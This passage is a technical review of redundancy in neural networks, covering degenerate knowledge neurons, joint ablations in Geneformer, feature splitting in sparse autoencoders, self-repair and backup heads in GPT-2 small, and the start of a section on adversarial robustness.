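Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for redundant neurons that store the same fact in language models. They used fill-in-the-blank questions such as "The capital of Tanzania is ___". To find the neurons that matter for a fact, they raised each MLP neuron's activation step by step from a neutral baseline to its actual value and added up the effects on the probability of the right answer. Neurons with high totals are called knowledge neurons.

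Chen and colleagues define a set of knowledge neurons as degenerate if suppressing any part of the set barely changes the answer's probability but suppressing the whole set lowers it sharply. They borrow the word from biology, where it describes different structures that can do the same job. They avoid "redundant" because it suggests that an engineer could delete the spare neurons without doing harm. Each neuron may help with other facts too, so deleting it could damage those.

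Checking the definition in full takes too many tests, since 30 knowledge neurons have more than a billion subsets. Chen and colleagues therefore looked only for pairs. They excluded every neuron whose suppression did noticeable damage on its own, then suppressed the rest two at a time. They found degenerate pairs in two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT, and in the monolingual BERT and GPT-2, so the pairs are not just one copy of a fact for each language.

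*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) later cast doubt on these pairs by applying the pairwise method to GPT-2 with a different set of facts. Suppressing one neuron of a pair raised the probability of the right answer by 0.8% on average, and suppressing both lowered it by only 0.9%. If suppressing both has so little effect, neither neuron can be an important backup for the other.

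The 2024 paper therefore replaces pairs of neurons with groups of any size. It treats two knowledge neurons in neighbouring layers as close if a large weight connects them, and measures longer distances along chains of such connections. The method then merges neurons into clusters as it raises a distance threshold from zero. It keeps the clusters that stay unchanged over a wide range of thresholds and can produce the right answer when active. Each remaining cluster should be able to express the fact without the others.

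In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of a fact's clusters lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. In the typical cases that Chen and colleagues report, with between two and seven clusters per fact, the drops were 3% to 12% for partial suppression and 32% to 92% for full suppression. Most of the damage came with the loss of the last cluster, as expected if any one of them is enough. The gap was much smaller when the clusters were chosen with K-means, a standard clustering method. Partial suppression then lowered the probability by 34% and full suppression by 39%.

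These are the best results in this section for spare detectors of a single concept, but they don't show that the clusters hold the same information. A language model scores each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a function that flattens out near 100%. Suppose there are two possible answers, and two clusters each add 3 points to the right answer's lead, for a total of 6. The right answer's probability is 99.8% with both clusters, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither. Removing one cluster therefore lowers the probability by 4.5% of its original value, and removing both lowers it by 50%, which resembles the pattern in GPT-2. This could happen even if one cluster represented "an African city" and the other "a seat of government".

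The distinction may not matter much for behaviour, since either cluster is enough to produce the right answer. It matters to someone trying to erase a concept, because each cluster with different information needs its own search. The search in GPT-2 was also incomplete. With every known cluster suppressed, the right answer still kept 44% of its original probability on average, so other parts of the network must have contributed to it. Some of those parts may become active only after the damage, as backup attention heads do.

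Chen and colleagues also tested whether the clusters help with noisy input. They replaced, added or deleted part of each question and compared the answer's probability before and after. The change did more harm when they had suppressed the degenerate neurons than when they had suppressed the same number of random ones. This supports a link between spare detectors and robustness. But suppressing the degenerate neurons could also have reduced the right answer's lead over other answers, which would make any further disturbance more harmful whether or not those neurons were copies.

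### Joint ablations in Geneformer

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, used joint ablation on Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov selected latents linked to the same biological process, such as cell division, from sparse autoencoders for the model's layers. Kendiukhov then removed these latents alone and together, and measured how much the activity of other latents changed in the last layer.

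For three latents A, B and C, the result is the ratio

R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

Each d is the average change in a last-layer latent after the ablation, divided by a standard deviation. If the three effects add up, R is 1. Kendiukhov found an average R of 0.59 for seven triplets from the same process. In an earlier test of 20 pairs, the corresponding ratio had a median of 0.74. Kendiukhov concludes that the latents carry much the same information.

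A ratio below 1 is not what spare copies should produce, however. Removing one of two backups should do little and removing both should do a lot, so the joint effect should exceed the sum of the single ones. This table gives idealised effects for three relationships between a pair of features:

| Relationship between A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
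| Each makes its own contribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A acts only through B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

GPT-2's clusters fit the first row. For facts with two clusters, suppressing one caused an average loss of 7.9% and suppressing both caused a loss of 53%, so the ratio of the joint loss to the sum of the separate losses was about 3.4. Geneformer's ratio of 0.74 lies between the second and third rows. Joint effects larger than the sum, which Kendiukhov calls "synergy", occurred in only 7 of 5,000 measurements, which is evidence against backups by the standard of the GPT-2 study.

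The latents in each triplet are likely to form a chain, because they came from layers 0, 5 and 11, and the first could affect the last layer through the other two. Kendiukhov's companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), found many such connections. In 80.1% of 52,116 significant effects of one latent on a later one, removing the earlier latent reduced the later one's activity. If removing the layer-0 latent already weakens the other two, removing those as well can have little further effect. In most triplets, removing the third latent after the first two did add very little, whereas if the latents were backups for one another, removing the last one should do the most damage.

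Copies also don't easily explain the result for the only triplet that combined two processes, DNA repair and cell division, though one triplet isn't conclusive. Its latents have less in common, so they should overlap less, but its ratio was 0.56, slightly lower than the average for triplets from a single process.

The effect measure may also lower the ratio. If d divides by the variation in the change from cell to cell, the joint d can be smaller than the sum of the separate ones even for unrelated features. Suppose two ablations have equal average effects, with equal, independent variation between cells. Together they double the average change but multiply its standard deviation by √2, so the joint d is √2 times a single one and the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71. For three ablations, it is 1/√3, or 0.58. These values are close to Kendiukhov's 0.74 and 0.59, though the example assumes no copying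 or chains. To look for spare copies, researchers could repeat the experiment with latents from the same layer and report the raw change in activity.

### Many latents for one direction

A more basic problem with treating latents as detectors is that the number of latents for a concept depends partly on the dictionary the sparse autoencoder has learned. A large dictionary often breaks a broad concept into narrow pieces, which researchers call feature splitting. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of punctuation. For the same network, one dictionary may have a latent for all punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general.

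In feature absorption, a general latent remains but fails to activate on some instances of its concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent that responds to female names such as "Mary" and "Jane" but not to "Lily", because another latent specialises in that name. This happens because the sparsity target favours using fewer active latents. Suppose the network represents "Lily" as f + l, where f is its direction for female names and l is specific to Lily. A dictionary with the directions f and l needs two active latents to rebuild this sum exactly, while a dictionary with f and f + l needs only one.

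The second dictionary appears to contain two detectors for female names, although the network uses the single direction f for all such names. An engineer who ablates only the general latent will find that the model still treats "Lily" as a female name, and may conclude that the network had a backup. *C²R* (2026) describes splitting and absorption as two forms of the same redundancy between latents. It scores how far a feature leaks into a second latent, from 0 when the first latent carries all of the feature to 1 when the second points in the same direction.

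Delisle and Tan (2026) prove in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that perfect reconstruction doesn't determine how many latents a direction has. Their proof covers autoencoders that limit only the number of active latents, and activations that vary along a single direction. In this setting, infinitely many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, and two of them can be almost entirely different.

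The construction is short. Let v be the network's direction and a its value, which is positive here, and let u be any direction at right angles to v. All directions have length 1. For an angle θ between 0° and 90°, the dictionary contains

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both latents are active with value a/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly a · v. Negative values require two more latents that point the opposite way. Another dictionary can work just as well with u replaced by a direction at right angles to both u and v. The cosine similarity between latents from the two dictionaries is cos² θ, which is 0.07 when θ is 75°. A third dictionary could use a single latent that points along v.

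The pair of latents also behaves differently from a pair of backups. When θ is 75° and a is 1, removing both latents leaves a squared error of 1, because the signal is gone, but removing only one leaves a larger squared error of 3.7, because the other's part along u no longer cancels.

In the middle layers of many language models, one direction accounts for most of the variance in activations. Delisle and Tan found that its share ranged from 70% to 99.9%, which they attribute to a few extremely large activation values. They trained autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much removing each one harmed the model. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Much of the harm occurred because the removed latent no longer cancelled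 parts of other latents. Removing only the part of each top latent at right angles to the dominant direction reproduced nearly all of the harm.

The number of latents involved changed greatly with the training method, even though GPT-2 itself stayed the same. Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the size of the latents' activations, which discourages cancelling pairs. When each latent in a pair is 75° from v, their activations add up to 3.9, compared with 1 for a single latent along v. With the penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred in other runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and reconstruction quality changed by less than 1%. The number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction grew from about 65 to about 1,307 per dictionary.

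Shi and colleagues describe a similar case from a study by Braun and colleagues. A dictionary trained to rebuild a layer's activations had 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance, while one trained end to end to preserve the model's output had two. Ablation showed that the direction had no function after the first position in the text, so the number of latents was poor evidence of how much the model used it.

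A sensible label for each latent doesn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers froze a dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. This control scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions in words predict a latent's activity, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary. But trained dictionaries did markedly better than a random one on a test that used latents to control a known circuit, so learned directions carry information about the network.

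Better training can reduce some of these effects. Matryoshka autoencoders train a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest dictionary has room only for broad concepts, so later latents have less chance to absorb them. Martin-Linares and Ling retrained such an autoencoder seven times on Gemma-2-2B, carrying the most useful detection directions over from each round to the next. Only 197 of about 65,000 latents were in the selected core after both of the last two rounds. The selection filtered strictly for importance, so 197 isn't an estimate of how many concepts the model has.

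Some cases have no correct count. If two latents in the same layer are always active together in the same proportion, their sum is a single direction, and counting them as one detector or two makes no difference to how the network behaves. They are separate detectors only if one still works when the other fails and later layers can use either one alone. The suppression test on GPT-2's clusters comes closer to checking this than counting latents does.

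### An illustration of the trade-off

Suppose a concept has k detectors and any one of them is enough for the network to use it. Random damage disables each detector with probability 0.1, independently of the others. An editor who wants to remove the concept finds and disables each one with probability 0.9, again independently. The concept survives damage unless all k detectors fail, and the editor succeeds only by finding all k:

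P(survives damage) = 1 − 0.1ᵏ

P(fully removed) = 0.9ᵏ

These probabilities are an illustration, since nobody has measured them in a real network.

| Detectors | Survives damage | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59.0% |

The first few spare detectors provide nearly all the protection. Going from three detectors to five raises the concept's chance of surviving damage by only 0.1 percentage points, but lowers the chance of removing it fully by 14 points. To have a 90% chance of removing all five, the editor would need a 97.9% chance of finding each one.

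The gain in survival depends on independent failures. Suppose instead that in 2% of cases a single cause, such as a blurred photograph or the loss of a shared input, disables every detector at once. To keep each detector's total failure rate at 10%, let each also fail separately in 8.2% of the remaining cases. Survival is then

P(survives damage) = 0.98 × (1 − 0.082ᵏ)

The chance of keeping the concept is 90% with one detector, 97.95% with three and just under 98% with five. Adding more detectors can't raise it above 98%. With three detectors, the risk of losing the concept is about 2%, twenty times what it would be if the detectors failed independently.

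A shared dependency can also help the editor. Suppose that in half of all attempts, the editor disables a common source that every detector needs. In the other half, the editor has to find the detectors separately, with a probability of 0.8 for each, so that the overall rate per detector is still 0.9. Full removal then has a probability of

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ

That is 75.6% for three detectors and 66.4% for five, and it never falls below 50%, however many detectors the network has.

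## What the rest of the network does when a component is removed

When researchers ablate one component of a transformer, later components receive a different input, and their outputs often change in a way that partly compensates for the removal. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single run of the network, with all the weights fixed, unlike recovery from further training. Counting detectors one at a time misses this effect because it assumes that each detector behaves the same way whether or not the others are working. Some self-repair involves no second copy of what was removed, so it is not always a sign of redundancy.

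### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case involves indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, does this with a set of heads that Wang and colleagues mapped in 2023. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name. Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

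A language model gives each possible next word a score called a logit. Researchers usually measure success on this task by the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The intact model's average margin is 2.57, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of "Mary".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set the outputs of the three name-movers to zero, and the margin fell by only 0.28. The odds were still about 10 to 1. They attribute this to eight backup heads, which Wang and colleagues had identified by removing the name-movers and looking at how the direct effects of other heads changed. Removing heads from both groups shows how far they cover for each other:

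| Heads removed | Losses from removing each head alone, added up | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven separate removals added together. A ratio above 1 is a sign of backups, as it was for the clusters of neurons that store facts in GPT-2. For random sets of eleven heads, the ratio was about 1. About half of the margin in favour of Mary remains without the eleven heads, so other parts of the network must also contribute to it.

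The direct effect of a head is what its own output adds to the margin, leaving aside its influence on later layers. Gong and colleagues measured it for every head before and after they removed the name-movers:

| Heads | Direct effect, intact | Direct effect, name-movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

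The backups therefore made up for less than half of the loss. The other heads made up for slightly more than the backups did, by changing from a net push towards John to a small push towards Mary. These heads include two negative name-movers, which normally push against the name that the name-movers copy.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name-movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs, so that the backups could not respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57 points. The backups' response therefore affects the answer, but 0.57 is only a quarter of the 2.24 points that the whole network recovered. The true share could be somewhat larger, because other heads may have responded more strongly when the backups could not.

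Name-movers and backups also depend on the same earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads. When Gong and colleagues removed those instead, the margin fell by 1.31, about as much as it did without all eleven name-movers and backups. The backups don't help when the S-inhibition signal is missing, so someone trying to disable the behaviour could target that signal without having to find the backups.

### The Hydra effect

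McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's top answer, as layer 20 did when they replaced layer 18's output, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed.

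The Hydra effect is named after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace those cut off. McGrath and colleagues note that the comparison is inexact because the repair is incomplete on average. They also found that the late MLP layers, which lowered the top answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

Chinchilla 7B shows the Hydra effect even though it was trained without dropout, which trains networks to work with missing neurons, and without either of two related methods that skip whole layers at random. Self-repair can therefore arise in a network that was never trained with parts missing. Dropout might still strengthen it, but researchers would have to compare models that differ only in dropout to find out.

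McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less harm than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause. They had expected at least as much harm, because ablation could also disrupt later layers that use the layer's output.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the gap between these two quantities as their measure:

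self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token (a word or part of a word) after ablating a head, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it removes nearly all of that effect, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit drops by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same formula applied to the margin in the name task gives −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, which is 89% of the name-movers' direct effect.

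Repair is usually less complete than that. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of language models by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They ran the models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the logit still fell noticeably on average, so Rushing and Nanda call the repair imperfect.

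Rushing and Nanda call self-repair noisy because it varies so much from one token to the next, even for a single head. On some tokens the network made up for almost none of the head's direct effect. On others it overcompensated, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect on a given token did not predict how much the logit would change when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this variation, and they identified two that contribute.

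### Rescaling

Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, this factor drops to a smaller value, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no later heads or MLP layers to influence, Rushing and Nanda derive

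Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, and rescaling by S/S′ raises this to 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. If S/S′ were 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07.

Ablating a head with a large direct effect tends to shorten the residual stream, because the head usually writes in much the same direction as other components that promote the same token. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The stream got shorter (S/S′ > 1) on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

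Across models, rescaling makes up for an estimated 30% of a head's direct effect. This is a rough figure, because the percentages were often extreme and were capped at 0 and 100. Rescaling carries no information about the concept. It preserves an answer only if other components already increase its score, and it would amplify a wrong answer in the same way.

### Anti-erasure

Some later components partly cancel what earlier ones have written, which researchers call erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both the 1 and the neuron's reason to subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, even though no component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this effect anti-erasure.

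They found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often account for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differ between prompts, which may be one reason the repair is noisy. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but these changes mostly cancelled out.

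Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, to explain why the backups in the name task begin to copy the name, which neither rescaling nor anti-erasure explains. In this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer that each layer refines. If a name-mover has already copied the name, later heads that could do the same do not copy it again. If the name-mover is missing, the signal that a name is needed remains in the stream, and the next capable head responds to it.

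The backup heads copy names in other kinds of text, which supports this hypothesis. They also do so in the name task when researchers feed them the input that the name-movers normally receive. This suggests that the backups are ordinary heads with their own functions, and that the name-movers usually copy the name first. The hypothesis doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda note that induction heads, which continue a sequence the model has seen before, don't appear to benefit from self-repair.

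### Dormant backups

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what the compensating parts are doing before anyone removes anything. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant parts that become important only after a removal. To find them, they compare the effect of removing each head in two conditions:

score = (effect of removing the head after the name-movers are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

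Conditional co-ablation measures how far removing a head shifts the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary, once with another component already removed and once with that component intact. The head's score is the first effect minus the second. A dormant backup scores high because it matters only when the other component is missing. A head that matters equally in both conditions, or in neither, scores zero.

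The test of conditional co-ablation was to rank the 141 heads other than the name-movers and check where the eight known backups landed. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best standard method for estimating each head's importance in the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads, which did about as much damage as removing the name-movers, lowered the AUC to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. Even in the ranking that scored 0.941, only four of the top eight heads were known backups.

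The comparison with 0.665 overstates how well hidden the backups are. In an appendix, Gong and colleagues rank heads by how closely the strength of their output follows that of the name-movers in the intact model, which scores 0.93. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name scores 0.96, but requires knowing what name-movers attend to. The intact model therefore contains good clues to which heads are backups, but methods that measure only how much each head currently affects the answer miss these clues.

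The advantage of conditional co-ablation is also less clear outside this task. Across four kinds of attention head, including the name-movers, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did. Gong and colleagues tested eight other language models on repeated sequences, removing four induction heads from each plus ten more chosen by conditional co-ablation. Averaged over model families, this did 6.7 times as much damage as removing the four with ten random heads. When the ten were chosen by a method that used only the intact model, the damage was 6.9 times as much.

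### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts already counteract the signal in the intact model, so no dormant part has to become active after an ablation. The ablation only removes what they were counteracting. This is anti-erasure, but they propose it as the general explanation and try to measure it as a fixed property of each component.

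They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Every statement had a partner with the opposite truth value and nearly the same wording. This allowed them to shift the core's activation gradually from its value on one statement to its value on the other. They express each shift as a dose:

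λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the value imposed on the core, m is the midpoint between the core's natural values on the original statement and its partner, and Δ is the partner's value minus the original's. The intact model has a dose of 1. At a dose of 0, the core carries no information about whether the statement is true, and at −1 it has the partner's value.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting the neuron to 2 gives a dose of 0. Ablating it by setting it to zero gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0)/(−2) = −2. The ablation was meant to remove the signal, but it reverses the signal and pushes it well past the partner's value.

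For each later direction, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution E, the amount by which the margin for the correct verdict falls if they swap the direction's activation for its value on the partner. They propose that

E = own + γλ

The constant "own" is a direction's contribution when the core carries no information about whether the statement is true, and the slope γ is how much the core's signal changes that contribution. A direction is called a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if its slope is positive.

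One neuron in Mistral has an own value of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. In the intact model it contributes −0.79, which counts against the correct verdict. Its contribution is −0.39 at a dose of 0 and about zero at a dose of −1. An ablation equivalent to a dose of 0 would therefore raise the neuron's contribution by 0.40. This would look like compensation, even though the neuron's own value and slope had not changed.

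Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions in layers after the core, choosing ones whose weights link them to words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. However, they counted a direction as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, and a curved response can also meet that criterion.

A separate test of whether the relationship is linear gave mixed results. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variance in each model. But a curve predicted them better, and the responses flattened out beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their data don't establish a linear relationship, but the data do show that the contributions change smoothly with the core's signal.

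They repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small, changing the signal in two of the three name-movers. Of ten later-layer heads in the known circuit, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues label five of these seven as backups. But the steepest slope by far was −0.89, for a negative name-mover, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), and the next steepest was −0.13. Earlier research had shown that head 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Such a strong response from a head that isn't a backup fits Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which heads other than the backups made up for nearly half of the lost direct effect.

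### How much is rescaling

Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the change in the three directions they checked, one in each of three models. Rushing and Nanda's estimate is 30%, but they deleted components, which usually shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced the core's activation with another natural or exaggerated value, which doesn't necessarily shorten it, and they say their figure doesn't apply to deletion.

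Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers while keeping the normalisation factors at their original values, and the backups' scores kept 81% of their size. Rescaling therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the backups' increase in importance in the name task.

### Where the two accounts conflict

In both accounts, some components contribute more to the answer after an ablation. The accounts differ on whether those components were inactive beforehand or were already counteracting the signal.

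In the intact model, the eight backups in the name task together add 0.57 to the margin for the correct name, and removing them one at a time lowers it by amounts that total 0.37. So "working against" doesn't describe them if it means lowering the margin. A negative slope means only that a head's contribution shrinks as the name-movers' signal grows, and the contribution can stay positive throughout.

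The two descriptions can fit the same component. One direction in Mistral has an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. According to the fitted line, it contributes 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 at a dose of 0 and 0.188 at a dose of −1. It meets Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight, but like a dormant backup, it contributes almost nothing until the core's signal weakens.

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be invisible in an intact model by constructing one whose total output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is the signal from the main heads and b is the signal from the backup. When q is 1, the backup has no effect, and when q is 0, it supplies the whole answer. Its contribution, (1 − q)b, follows a straight line as q falls, so a straight line does not rule out a dormant backup.

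A backup that switches on at some threshold would be harder to reconcile with Ahmad and colleagues' account. Gong and colleagues' data give little sign of one. They weakened the name-movers in four equal steps and measured the average loss from then removing one of the backups:

| Reduction in the name-movers' output | Further loss from removing a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
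| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The loss grows by nearly the same amount at every step, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. But the losses are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and they could look just as smooth if each head switched on abruptly at a different point on each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

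To distinguish between the accounts, researchers could vary the name-movers' output in small steps and record each backup's contribution on each prompt, with the normalisation factors fixed. They should also make the name-movers stronger than normal, since both studies only weakened or reversed the signal. The contribution of a backup with a threshold would stay the same for small changes in either direction, whereas a counterweight's would respond to even the smallest change and fall below its usual level when the name-movers were stronger.

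Head 10.6, one of the known backups, would be a good place to start because the two studies reach different results on it. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, since its direct effect rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name-movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of only −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. The first result is a direct effect after a deletion, while the second comes from a swap and includes effects through later layers. Applying both measures to both interventions would show which of these differences matters.

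To remove a behaviour, an editor also has to remove any backup that takes over. But the Mistral neuron with an own value of −0.39 still works against the correct verdict after the core has lost its signal, so disabling it would strengthen the behaviour. In both cases the component's contribution rises after the ablation, so the editor has to check whether it ends up positive or negative.

### Judging a component by ablation

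Because of self-repair, a small effect from ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Each of the three name-movers directly contributes an average of 0.84 to the margin in the intact model, but removing one of them alone reduces the margin by only about 0.10 because the rest of the model compensates. Rushing and Nanda question whether a component in this position has a single "true effect".

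Self-repair is probably less of a problem for research that only has to decide which components belong to a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they will still stand out even if their importance is underestimated by half. Borderline components are easier to misjudge, especially if self-repair is stronger for some components than for others. On narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, even the main components can look unimportant.

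The replacement value also affects the result. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zeros, which distort the length of the residual stream the most, or keeping the normalisation factors fixed. Using an average value doesn't fully solve the problem. Ahmad and colleagues calculated where the average would fall on their dose scale for the two name-movers they studied. It was close to 0 for a typical pair of prompts, but for one of the heads it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of pairs. Running an experiment at several doses would show how much its conclusion depends on the replacement value.

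Removing components together can reveal backups that single removals miss, but researchers can't try every combination. Conditional co-ablation needs only two runs per candidate head plus two shared runs, for a total of 284 in the name task, but researchers must already know the main heads. If the method finds a group of heads, researchers still have to remove them together to confirm that they can replace each other.

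An increase in another component's contribution doesn't establish redundancy, because rescaling and anti-erasure can also cause it. Better evidence comes from holding the component at its original output during the ablation, as Gong and colleagues did with the backups, and checking whether the answer gets worse. Even then, the component may not hold a copy of the missing information, because a counterweight held at its original output would keep opposing the answer and also lower the margin. Researchers therefore also need to remove the component after the ablation and check that the answer gets worse.

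## Whether redundancy and superposition help against adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes the network's input but leaves the network itself intact. Buono and colleagues expect spare detectors to help against some attacks, but this works only if the changed input doesn't fool all the detectors. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition may make a network more vulnerable, because overlapping features give an attacker extra ways to change its output.

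### Random and chosen disturbances

Suppose n neurons carry the same value and the next layer averages them. Let a disturbance of size e be one that changes their activations by amounts whose squares add up to e². If its direction is random, each neuron changes by about e/√n. The signs of these changes are also random, so averaging reduces the effect by another factor of √n, and the average moves by about e/n. An attacker who can choose the direction can change every neuron by e/√n with the same sign. This moves the average by e/√n, the most that a disturbance of size e can move it.

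Most attackers can't reach the activations and have to change the input. If all n neurons copy the same input, changing that input by e changes every copy by e, and the average moves by the full e. These are the effects when e is 1:

| Disturbance of size 1 | Effect on one neuron | Effect on the average of 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction in the activations | 1 | about 0.01 |
| Chosen direction in the activations | 1 | 0.1 |
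| Change to the shared input | 1 | 1 |

The change to the shared input alters the activations by a total length of 10, so copying amplifies the attacker's disturbance as much as the signal. Copying gives tenfold protection against changes the attacker makes directly to the activations, but only if each copy has full strength. If the network instead spreads a feature of fixed length over 100 neurons, a chosen disturbance moves the best readout by the full e.

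Detectors that rely on different parts of the input can provide some protection. Suppose a network can recognise a dog from any one of its ears, paws, tail or fur. If hiding each takes a change of length r to a separate part of the image, hiding all four takes a change of length 2r, because the squared lengths add up to 4r². In general, k such detectors make the required change √k times as large. They provide no such benefit under another common rule, which limits the change to each pixel separately, because changing one part of the image then leaves the attacker just as free to change the rest. Spare detectors can also help an attacker who wants the network to report a dog that isn't there, because the attacker only has to trigger whichever of the four is easiest to trigger.

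Resistance to random noise is poor evidence of resistance to attack. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier with d inputs withstands random noise about √d times as large as the smallest change that flips its answer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the factor is about 388. Franceschi (2018) shows in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* that the same scaling holds for Gaussian noise in linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. Fawzi (2016) extends the comparison in *Robustness of classifiers* to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries don't curve too sharply. None of these results depends on whether the classifier has redundant detectors.

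### How overlap could help an attacker

Elhage and colleagues base their hypothesis on WᵀW, the interference matrix of their toy network. Without superposition, its first row is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so an attacker can change the first output only by changing the first input. With superposition, the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). The attacker can also raise the inputs with positive entries and lower those with negative ones, and these small effects add up.

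The rows also show how much the attacker gains. Define the interference of feature i as

Iᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

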